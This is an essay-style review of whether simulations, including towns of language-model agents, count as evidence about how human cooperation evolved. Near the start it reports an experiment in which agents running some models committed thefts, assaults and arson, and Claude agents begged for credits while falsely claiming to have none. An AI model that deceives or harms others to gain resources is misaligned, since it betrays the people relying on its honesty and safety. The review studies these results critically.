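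The crime counts below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post on Emergence AI's website, and the other figures come from Akkil and colleagues. The last column counts cases in which an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when the town's ledger showed it had some.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Thefts, assaults and arson | Confirmed false claims of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
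| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture | 3 | 352 | 7 |

The agents in the Grok town all died within about four days. Those running GPT-5-mini died within seven because they did not do what was needed to get energy. Their deaths are hard to reconcile with Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that training on human text gives models survival-oriented habits regardless of their design. The Claude town had no crimes but the most begging under false pretences, so ranking the towns by crime alone would have hidden the kind of cheating that matters most for reciprocity.

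Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up "several times" and published figures from one representative run. They report that the general outcome was the same each time but the numbers varied, and make no statistical claims. Agents in a town react to one another, so each town is a single observation even if it logs thousands of actions. If the repeated runs were as consistent as reported, it is reasonable to infer that changing the model caused the large differences, such as those between the Claude and Gemini towns. The published figures cannot be used to estimate each model's usual crime rate or to identify which feature of a model's training was responsible.

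Claims about the mixed town are weaker. The company's post says that Claude agents there adopted coercive tactics from their neighbours. In the paper's data, one of the two Claude agents committed three violations and the other committed none, out of 8,168 actions between them. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 recorded violations, while the third committed three. (The company's post gives the total as 352.) Agents with the same model in the same town differed this much, so a change in a few agents' behaviour between towns is poor evidence that their neighbours influenced them.

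Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers thought the agents had time to "evolve" distinct traits. The agents could change through experience, but none were born in any of the towns. Agents in the mixed town approved the creation of one new agent, but it never appeared.

Anyone who uses such a town to model human society has to choose a language model, in addition to making the six decisions that every modeller makes. This choice can determine the outcome as completely as a payoff table does, and a language model is much harder to inspect.

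### What the agents have already read

An agent trained on text about an experiment may repeat the published result, a problem called training-data contamination. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raised this objection to an experiment on social conventions. In the experiment, agents from a population were paired and each chose a name, gaining 100 points if the two names matched and losing 50 if they did not. The whole population came to use the same name. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most correctly identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a choice after a match as the best move. Many also predicted how the game would end.

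In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended their experiment. When asked, every model described the game as being against a single partner. If agents had stuck to their first successful name, different pairs would have kept different names and the population would not have agreed. A committed minority could also overturn an established name, which would not have happened if the agents had been following a memorised script. But Flint Ashery and colleagues conceded that contamination may rule out using the ultimatum game. In their informal tests, most models' explanations cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

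Using a game that no model had read about would solve only part of the problem for evolutionary psychology. The people who wrote the training text already had whatever tendencies to retaliate, share or favour relatives the theory tries to explain. A model could learn the same behaviour from their text whether those tendencies came from natural selection, culture or general learning, so researchers cannot infer from its behaviour which explanation is right.

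*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes training data as "genetic memory", which makes it easy to confuse a model's response to a simulation with behaviour that evolved in it. In the paper's simulations, attacks made up 9–14% of actions when agents had to compete to survive, and there were none when all agents survived and competed only to reproduce. This difference came from an already trained model responding to two situations, neither of which had shaped it. It is therefore not evidence about evolution, and doesn't count against Daly and Wilson, who explain male violence by competition for mates.

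### What a match with human behaviour is worth

Their training makes these agents unsuitable as evidence of the origins of human behavior, but it may make them useful for studying people now. If a model has learned enough about how people behave, researchers can use it to decide which experiments on people are worth running.

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, simulated a human experiment on punishment by bystanders. In the experiment, a bystander sees someone refuse to share $10 and can pay $2 to take $6 from that person. A new player then decides how much money to entrust to the bystander. People entrust more to bystanders who punished, and those bystanders return more.

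Agents running GPT-4o with a basic prompt punished every time. Giving them different personalities produced some variation, but the new players still trusted punishers no more than non-punishers. They sent punishers 22% more only after Cross and colleagues also prompted them to consider what kind of person their partner was. Cross and colleagues conclude that personality differences and reasoning about other minds are both essential for reproducing the human result. That may be true of GPT-4o, but they added prompts until the agents matched people, so the match is weak evidence that the human result depends on both.

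They then used the matched agents to make new predictions. Agents punished much less when nobody would find out, but did not stop altogether. In a separate game with a common pool, agents contributed more when they could talk before each round. Experimenters can check both results with real people, and the first is relevant to whether people punish only for their reputation.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared 12 models with published human data, using 9,115 runs. In a common-pool game, people contribute about half their money in the first round and about 15% by the tenth. Eight of eleven models matched the first figure, but none matched the second, and seven contributed more as the game went on. A simple hand-written rule, under which agents contribute if others do, produced a decline from 48% to 7%. People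 contribute more when they have the option to punish, but that option lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared.

Minor details of the prompt also mattered. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

To test for contamination, Bin Tareaf changed familiar games so that the published human behaviour was no longer the best strategy. In one version of the ultimatum game, a responder who refused an offer still got 40 of the 100 points, so it should have refused anything less. Only one of the 12 models set the right threshold. Another, Qwen3-32B, refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if repeating the published finding that people tend to refuse less than a third. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating always scored higher, the same model cooperated in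 the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as people often do in the last round of the ordinary game.

A model's ability to name a game when asked did not predict how it behaved, so Barrie and Törnberg's questions are not a reliable test of contamination. Bin Tareaf also found some support for each side in the dispute over conventions. When all agents saw the names in the same order, five models immediately agreed on the first one. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, populations running those models took 75 to 129 interactions to establish a convention, so the agents needed some negotiation. But they still settled on the same name, which suggests that the models had acquired a preference for it in training.

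All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and larger ones may match people better. Most of the human data came from Western university students.

Even a perfect match would not solve the identification problem. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) propose judging separately whether a simulation reproduces a pattern and whether it does so plausibly. They borrow the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can be used to multiply, though most people do not multiply that way. They argue that a simulation that only reproduces a pattern cannot be used to test what would happen under new conditions. By that standard, researchers can use Cross and colleagues' agents to form the hypothesis that discussion will increase cooperation, but they would need an experiment with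 people to confirm it.

### Adding selection and inheritance

A few researchers have added selection and inheritance to populations of language-model agents. An early example, *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (2023), describes how traits evolve in groups of these agents.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. No two agents met more than once, so donors could benefit from giving only through their reputation. After 12 rounds, the richest six survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. Over ten generations, populations running Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, followed by those running Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

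This is cultural evolution, as Vallinder and Hughes say. They told the agents in the prompt to maximise their resources and that the best-performing half would survive. A newcomer could therefore use reasoning to improve on what it had read, and the population might have changed even without selection.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses something closer to genes. An agent's genotype determines the set from which its strategy is drawn, and agents tend to copy the genotypes of peers with higher payoffs, with occasional mutations. The simulations cover 2,000 generations, with 100 runs for each game and group size, which allows much firmer conclusions about typical outcomes than one published run per town.

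*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) separates selection from reasoning most cleanly. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts, answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. In one market, a wrong answer incurred a fine of 500. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but each token (a word or piece of a word) in the output cost 1 unit. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, using prompts the language model wrote by altering those of successful agents. Agents had no memory and never learned how they were paid or how they were doing, so they could not plan for the market.

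The payment rules in the two markets put similar pressure on the first generation. The average agent was right about 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens, so it lost 500 × 0.63 − 100 = 215 units per round in the first market and about 210 in the second. To break even, it had to be right 80% of the time in the first market or use no more than 100 tokens in the second. A third set of populations had no payments, and two randomly chosen agents were replaced each round.

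| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

With ten runs per condition, the changes without selection were not statistically significant, but they suggest that the model tended to write prompts that encouraged more careful work. Akdeniz and van Veelen found a similar mutation bias behind generous offers in the ultimatum game. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that Vallinder and Hughes did not control for this bias. Final accuracy in the two markets still differed significantly from the level without selection, so selection had an effect in both.

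The collapse in accuracy is the most useful result for evolutionary psychology. Wrong answers became common in the second market because short answers were cheaper and more often wrong, although being wrong brought no advantage in itself. Someone who saw only the final population might invent a benefit for being wrong, which is the kind of mistake Gould and Lewontin warned about. Pilgrim and colleagues could rule out such a benefit because they had set the payments themselves.

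A similar experiment on reciprocity would show whether selection can spread instructions to reciprocate among language-model agents. It would be much weaker evidence about how reciprocity began in human ancestors. To evolve reciprocity, André and Nolfi's robots would have needed many mutations that brought no advantage at first. A language-model agent might need only one new sentence in its prompt, such as "help those who have helped you", because it has already learned from human writing how to recognise a favour and return it.

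## Whether a simulation counts as an experiment on evolution

Pilgrim and colleagues ran their markets much like a laboratory study in biology, with treatments, a control and repeats. Modellers often call such work an experiment. If they are right, a simulated population might partly substitute for rerunning human evolution, which nobody can do. But if a simulation is only a long calculation, an evolutionary psychologist who relies on one has to defend every assumption in it.

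In *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds*, Bullock describes the temptation to treat a program as a second world. The complexity scientist John Casti wanted to know whether a Super Bowl result was a fluke. Since the game could not be replayed, he suggested having a football video game simulate it many times and counting the wins. The count would depend on how the video game's programmers had rated the teams. The philosopher Mark Bedau made a similar suggestion about Stephen Jay Gould's question of whether life would again produce forms like today's if it started over with a small disturbance. The football programmers could at least watch both teams play a whole season, but biologists have only one history of life to check a program against.

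### A run as an argument

Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* that a study can give knowledge of the world in only two ways. Researchers can discover something by observing the thing itself or intervening in it, or they can infer it from what they already know or assume. Robert Millikan discovered the charge of the electron by suspending charged oil drops in an electric field, and his answer depended on what the drops did. A simulation has no contact with the system it is about, so Beisbart and Norton conclude that it is an inference, though one with far more steps than anyone could follow on paper.

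Most evolutionary simulations use random numbers for mutations and encounters, so the modeller cannot foresee the outcome any more than Millikan could foresee his. Beisbart and Norton argue that using random numbers does not make a simulation an experiment, and they illustrate this with a small calculation. The area of a quarter circle of radius 1 is π/4, or 0.7854, and averaging √(1 − *x*²) over random values of *x* between 0 and 1 gives an estimate of it. In one series, 100 random numbers gave 0.816 and 10,000 gave 0.785. The numbers could come from coin tosses, a Geiger counter or a formula. The method relies only on their being evenly spread, which the researcher already knows, so the researcher learns nothing new about the coin. An unknown outcome does not make a calculation an experiment either, since someone finding the square root of 234,398 may not know the answer beforehand but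 is not doing an experiment.

The same analysis applies to an evolving population. In Adami and Hintze's model, the premises are the payoffs, the five genes, the starting population and the rules for death, reproduction and mutation. Each round follows from the previous round and the next random numbers, so a run is a derivation of one possible history. Inferring what usually happens from a sample of runs requires a further argument, which is sound only if the runs are long and numerous enough. For example, Axelrod's runs of his norms model were too short to show that the norm would last.

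*Why computer simulations are not inferences* presents the rival view that simulations obey the logic of valid arguments but do not work like arguments in practice or yield knowledge in the same way. It calls them "surrogate experiments", which researchers knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of system. The label fits modellers' daily work, since they change one factor at a time and run controls. But it is little help to evolutionary psychologists, who must still show that the simulated population resembles human ancestors.

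Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, argues that a simulation can teach people something new even though it is an argument that only draws out what its premises contain. People rarely know everything that follows from what they assume, so a conclusion is new if nobody has drawn it before. Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000), in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, hold a similar view. In a simulation, as in a thought experiment, the conclusion follows from the premises, but not obviously, so the modeller has to investigate why the program behaved as it did. André and Nolfi did this when they bred reciprocating robots to learn why reciprocity had not evolved in their arena. Investigating a program this way resembles laboratory science, but its immediate subject is the program.

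Bullock traces the resemblance to a difference between programs and equations. A modeller who solves equations ends with a relation between quantities she defined herself, such as *rb* > *c*, and can usually see why it holds. A program can produce interesting behaviour long before its author understands it, and the author then has to recover any such relation from masses of output. Some biologists have used simulations as a step towards the mathematics. Maynard Smith worked out his first model of animal contests, with Price, by computer, and within a year he was analysing similar models mathematically. At a 1994 conference, Hamilton presented several simple simulations he had never thought of publishing, because they had only helped him reach the equations he did publish. A modeller who doesn't go on to the mathematics may come to treat a puzzling program as if it were a piece of nature.

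### Does it matter what the subjects are made of?

The philosophers Francesco Guala and Mary Morgan think experiments have an advantage over simulations because experiments share material with the things they are about. Parke (2014) sets out and disputes their argument in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*. When economists run an ultimatum game in a laboratory, the players are human beings, like the people whose behaviour the economists want to understand. The players bring whatever human psychology contains, including parts that no theory mentions, while a simulated player has only what its programmer supplied or allowed to evolve. Guala and Morgan therefore expect experiments to have greater external validity, which is the extent to which a result holds in the real system it is meant to inform.

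Parke agrees with another philosopher, Wendy Parker, that shared material does not always make an inference better. Parke's main example is an experiment that Richard Lenski's group began in 1988 by founding twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single cell and letting them evolve in identical flasks. By 2010 the populations had passed 50,000 generations. In three of them, the mutation rate had risen about a hundredfold by generation 10,000. Genes that interfere with DNA repair had spread along with beneficial mutations, because bacteria that never exchange genes cannot separate the two. The researchers inferred that the same might happen in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. That inference relies on the bacteria in the flasks being the same sort of organism as those pathogens.

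In one of the group's flasks, average cell size stayed level for 300 generations, grew by more than a quarter in the next 100, and then levelled off for another 300. The researchers attributed such jumps to rare beneficial mutations that swept through the population, and suggested that these sweeps might also explain sudden changes in the fossil record. This inference depends on the fossil species having lived in a constant environment and having had beneficial mutations only rarely, not on their resembling bacteria. A population in a computer can meet both conditions too.

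Parke concludes that two studies can't be ranked just because one is an experiment and the other a simulation. The ranking depends on the question and on how much researchers already know. For a new combination of drugs, tests on mice are more trustworthy than a computer model of the human body, because too much about the body is still unknown. But chemists know enough about bonds to calculate how swapping one atom will change the angles in a familiar molecule, so they would learn nothing more by doing it in the laboratory.

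Morgan also argues that experiments can confound researchers, whereas a modeller can in principle trace any surprise back to something in the model. Parke answers that simulations can be very surprising, and describes an incident in Avida. Its users wanted a population that could not adapt, so they had the program test a copy of each new mutant in a separate environment and kill any mutant that had improved. The population kept adapting because the organisms had evolved to detect the test's inputs and perform badly when they received them. Parke grants that material systems are probably better for finding hidden mechanisms inside individuals. Barbara McClintock, for example, was studying the colour patterns of maize when she discovered that its genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another, which nobody could have learned from Avida.

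By Parke's standard, simulations of human evolution suit some questions better than others. Whether rare cheats can spread among cooperators depends on payoffs and on who meets whom, and a modeller can represent both. Researchers know much less about how genes affect human generosity, so a program that represents those genes has the same weakness as the computer model of the body. Experiments on living people are limited too, because a student in a dictator game shares most of her biology with Pleistocene foragers, but not her upbringing, her use of money or her daily experience of strangers.

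### Digital organisms as a case of evolution

Evolution in a computer may be more like sorting a list, which a program really does, than like a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet. The organisms in Avida really do copy themselves, mutate and compete. Pennock (2007), in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence*, argues that such systems simulate the evolution of living things in one sense and are instances of evolution in another. In his account, every simulation captures some properties of its target and omits others, and practical purposes determine which properties count. An encyclopedia article, *Introduction to digital evolution*, compares the case to plants and animals, since nobody would call evolution in plants a simulation of evolution in animals.

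If Pennock is right, biologists can test general claims about selection directly on digital organisms. Suppose someone claims that selection always favours a certain outcome under certain conditions. If those conditions hold in Avida and the outcome does not appear, the claim is false, just as it would be if it failed in yeast. Clune and colleagues' own expectation about green-beard genes failed this way. Confirming a general claim is harder, because Avida is only one case and has its peculiarities. The encyclopedia article recommends comparing a range of very different systems.

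Pennock's argument gives much less support to claims about humans in particular. Evolution in oak trees is also real evolution, but studying it would not explain why people punish cheats. Huneman (2014), in *Mapping an expanding territory*, argues that a simulation can share features with one causal process in nature, but that in nature this process is always mixed with many others. He concludes that simulations used to test hypotheses about the world can provide only candidate explanations. One of his examples is a program by Craig Reynolds in which simulated "boids" match their neighbours' direction, avoid collisions and stay with the group. They move much like flocks of birds and schools of fish, although Reynolds put nothing specific to either into the program. The resemblance gives biologists a reason to look for similar rules in starlings or herring.

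### How much have cooperation models explained?

Arnold (2013), in *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, doubts that most simulations of cooperation provide even good candidate explanations. He distinguishes logical possibility from real possibility. Axelrod's work shows that reciprocity can spread under Axelrod's rules, so the idea contains no contradiction, but it does not show that such conditions exist in nature or that reciprocity would evolve if they did.

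Arnold examines two attempts to apply the model. In the 1980s the biologist Manfred Milinski studied sticklebacks, small fish that sometimes leave the shoal in pairs to approach a predator. He used a mirror to give a fish an apparent companion. When the companion hung back, the fish stopped advancing, and Milinski interpreted this as something like tit-for-tat. Other biologists pointed out that a fish is safer beside a companion than alone, so it might keep advancing for safety rather than to reward cooperation. After ten years of debate, Milinski and a colleague concluded that they could not tell from the data whether the behaviour was cooperative at all.

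Axelrod applied the model to the First World War, when soldiers on some stretches of the Western Front avoided shooting to kill as long as the enemy did the same. He drew on a history by Tony Ashworth, who found that such truces occurred in about a third of cases, but not where elite troops served. A modeller could accommodate this by giving elite troops different payoffs. Arnold objects that this adds nothing to Ashworth's explanation, since anyone could guess without a model that elite soldiers would be less willing to disobey orders.

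In both cases, nobody can measure the payoffs. An ape probably benefits when another picks lice off its back, but no one can say how many extra offspring this brings. Small errors in the payoffs would matter. Arnold simulated a population with seven strategies and the conventional payoffs, and after 50 generations tit-for-tat led with 38%. When he raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 3.5, unconditional cooperators led instead, also with 38%. To learn from this model whether retaliation is worthwhile, a biologist would have to measure offspring precisely enough to tell those two payoffs apart.

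Arnold accepts that a proof of possibility can be useful in some circumstances. He thinks Axelrod's model meets none of these conditions.

| When a proof of possibility is useful | Arnold's example | Why Axelrod's model falls short, according to Arnold |
|---|---|---|
| The result is unexpected, or people thought it impossible | Edward Lorenz's calculations, in which tiny initial differences led to completely different outcomes | Game theorists had known since the 1950s that cooperation can be stable in repeated games |
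| No other plausible explanation exists | Gregor Mendel's account of the ratios of traits in peas | Many other models produce the same behaviour |
| Researchers can identify the mechanism in the real world | Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods | Nobody can measure the payoffs |

In Schelling's model, agents of two colours live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours share their colour. Even if agents would accept a mixed area where only 30% of their neighbours share their colour, they end up in segregated ones. Researchers can survey real people about such preferences, and the result does not depend on the exact percentage or the layout of the grid. Arnold therefore regards these mild preferences as a real possible cause of segregation. In any particular city, however, the cause may be racism or house prices, so researchers have to check.

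Zollman gives the fullest reply to Arnold in a review of *Explaining Altruism*, an earlier book in which Arnold made similar criticisms. Arnold had argued that an explanatory simulation must include every known cause that matters. Zollman answers that physicists explain motion with frictionless planes, and that modellers leave out some causes to study a few others in isolation. He also thinks the fragility of the results may be a virtue. Altruism often fails in reality, for example in rush-hour traffic, so a model in which it evolved under almost any conditions would be hard to believe. As evidence that simulations have been useful, he cites two laboratory studies of human cooperation that drew on them.

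Zollman is right that idealisation is not in itself a fault. His point about fragility helps explain why cooperation is patchy, but a researcher explaining a particular case still has to measure whether its conditions favour cooperation, and Arnold says that measurement is missing.

Fields (2018), in *Empirical Support and Relevance for Models of the Evolution of Cooperation*, argues that Arnold's standards are too strict and that some modellers do use evidence. He points to Bowles and the economist Herbert Gintis, who drew on ethnography, biology and behavioural experiments. Bowles's calculation about prehistoric war supports both Arnold and Fields, because he took some of its quantities from data but had to guess another that mattered as much. Fields also objects that agents in these models start with the ability to cooperate or defect, so the models can show how cooperation survives but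 not how agents became able to cooperate. He recommends simulations that represent bodies and surroundings, and cites Bernard and colleagues' hunters as a step in that direction.

Checks against evidence are uncommon in agent-based modelling generally. In a 2009 survey, 65% of the articles did not completely validate their models. Arnold also relies on this survey in *What's wrong with social simulations?* (2013). In *Bootstrapping Knowledge About Social Phenomena Using Simulation Models* (2010), Edmonds thinks that many modellers represent their own idea of a process rather than something they have observed. He calls what they learn "personal" knowledge, because it trains their intuition but gives other researchers nothing reliable to build on. He would prefer modellers to use each simulation to rule out a possible process in a specific setting. Campennì and Schino came close to this when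 they recommended abandoning one explanation of how monkeys exchange favours.

### Growing a behaviour to explain it

The modeller Joshua Epstein gives simulation a much larger role. His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." In *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) he says that to explain a social pattern, a researcher must show how it could emerge within a realistic time among agents with believable minds.

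Epstein contrasts this with showing that a pattern is a Nash equilibrium. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues at the RAND Corporation play the prisoner's dilemma 100 times, and both players knew when the game would end. In the last round, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both should defect. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, so the equilibrium is to defect every time. The two players, one of whom headed RAND's mathematics department, cooperated in 68% and 78% of rounds. Even when people reach an equilibrium, a proof that it exists does not explain how they got there.

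Epstein holds that growing a pattern in a simulation is necessary for explaining it but not sufficient, because a program can produce the right pattern in an absurd way. Several sets of rules may also produce the same pattern, and researchers then need data on individuals to choose among them. He and Arnold thus agree that reproducing a pattern is not enough to identify its actual cause. The claim that growing a pattern is necessary is harder to accept for evolution. Hamilton derived his rule with algebra, without simulating a population, and biologists use it to explain why animals help their relatives. However, Epstein proposed his standard for social science.

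In most agent-based models the researcher writes the agents' rules, but an evolutionary psychologist wants to explain where such rules came from. Epstein's later proposal seems to help, because the researcher specifies the pattern to explain, the elements from which rules can be built and the permitted ways of combining them, rather than complete agents. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for agents that generate the pattern. Epstein first suggested this in a 1992 memorandum to the president of the Santa Fe Institute. The search may find families of rules nobody would have thought of, which partly answers García and Traulsen's complaint about strategies picked by hand.

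But this method uses evolution as a search tool. The algorithm favours agents that come closer to a pattern the researcher has chosen, whereas natural selection favoured ancestors that left more offspring, whatever pattern resulted. The method can therefore find minds that would produce a behaviour, but it can't show which of them would have evolved. For example, André and Nolfi could breed a reciprocator on purpose, but selection for collecting food never produced one.

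### When several models agree

Modellers who cannot measure ancestral conditions often try to show that their results hardly depend on them. The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument for this approach in 1966. He said that no manageable model can be as general, realistic and precise as one would like, so every model contains false simplifications. If several models with different simplifications give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Levins called a truth found this way "the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher Michael Weisberg later described this procedure, known as robustness analysis, in more detail. The researcher looks for a result that many models share, identifies the structure those models have in common, and concludes that the result will follow wherever that structure exists, if nothing interferes.

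The argument depends mainly on the models being independent. Suppose a conclusion is false and each of five models has a 30% chance of producing it anyway. If their errors are independent, all five will produce it only about once in 400 cases. If the error comes from an assumption that all five share, they will all produce it 30% of the time, and the four extra models add no evidence. The philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova object that models are rarely independent in the way the argument requires.

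A simulated result can hold across many settings and still depend on an assumption they all share. Delton and colleagues found that one-shot generosity evolved across a wide range of settings, but every setting used the same short list of strategies. When Zefferman changed the list, generosity nearly vanished. Models from different research teams can also share an assumption. Game models of reciprocity differ in their payoffs, memories and population sizes, but in most of them cooperating is a single ready-made move. Comparing them could not reveal the obstacle that André and Nolfi found when robots had to evolve the whole behaviour.

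Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, adds that a modeller who replaces a doubtful assumption must choose either a true one or an idealised one. If the new assumption is true, the modeller could have used it from the start and did not need robustness, and if it is idealised, the result still rests on an idealisation.

The dilemma is less troubling when the doubt is about a number. In Delton and colleagues' simulation, generosity survived over a wide range of shares of one-shot pairs, so within that model the result doesn't depend on the exact ancestral share. The dilemma also matters less when modellers vary assumptions to see which ones affect the result, as Roca and colleagues did for cooperation on a grid, so that a biologist who wants to apply the model knows what to measure first.

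### Refuting a claim of impossibility

A simulation can settle an argument by producing a result that someone has said could not happen, even though the result follows strictly from the simulation's assumptions. Some had claimed that punishment of free riders could last only through competition between groups, but it lasted without such competition in Krasnow and colleagues' simulation. Their assumptions may not describe any real society, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim about what selection can do.

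The counterexample must meet the conditions of the claim, however, and people can disagree about what the claim was. Arnold discusses a simulation by Rudolf Schüßler in which agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma but can leave a partner at any time. Defectors cheat and leave when their partner retaliates, while cooperators leave after a partner's first defection. Cooperators soon make up most of the population, even though defectors can move from victim to victim. Cooperators who find each other tend to stay together, so the agents looking for a new partner are mostly defectors, and a defector that leaves usually meets another defector.

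Schüßler thought his result undermined a classic assumption in sociology, which he attributed to Émile Durkheim and Talcott Parsons, that stable cooperation cannot emerge among rational egoists. Arnold replies that sociologists could accept the result for artificial agents and still maintain that humans, given their psychology, would not cooperate without shared norms. The result refutes anyone who argued from the logic of self-interest alone, but refuting a claim based on observations of people requires further observations of people.
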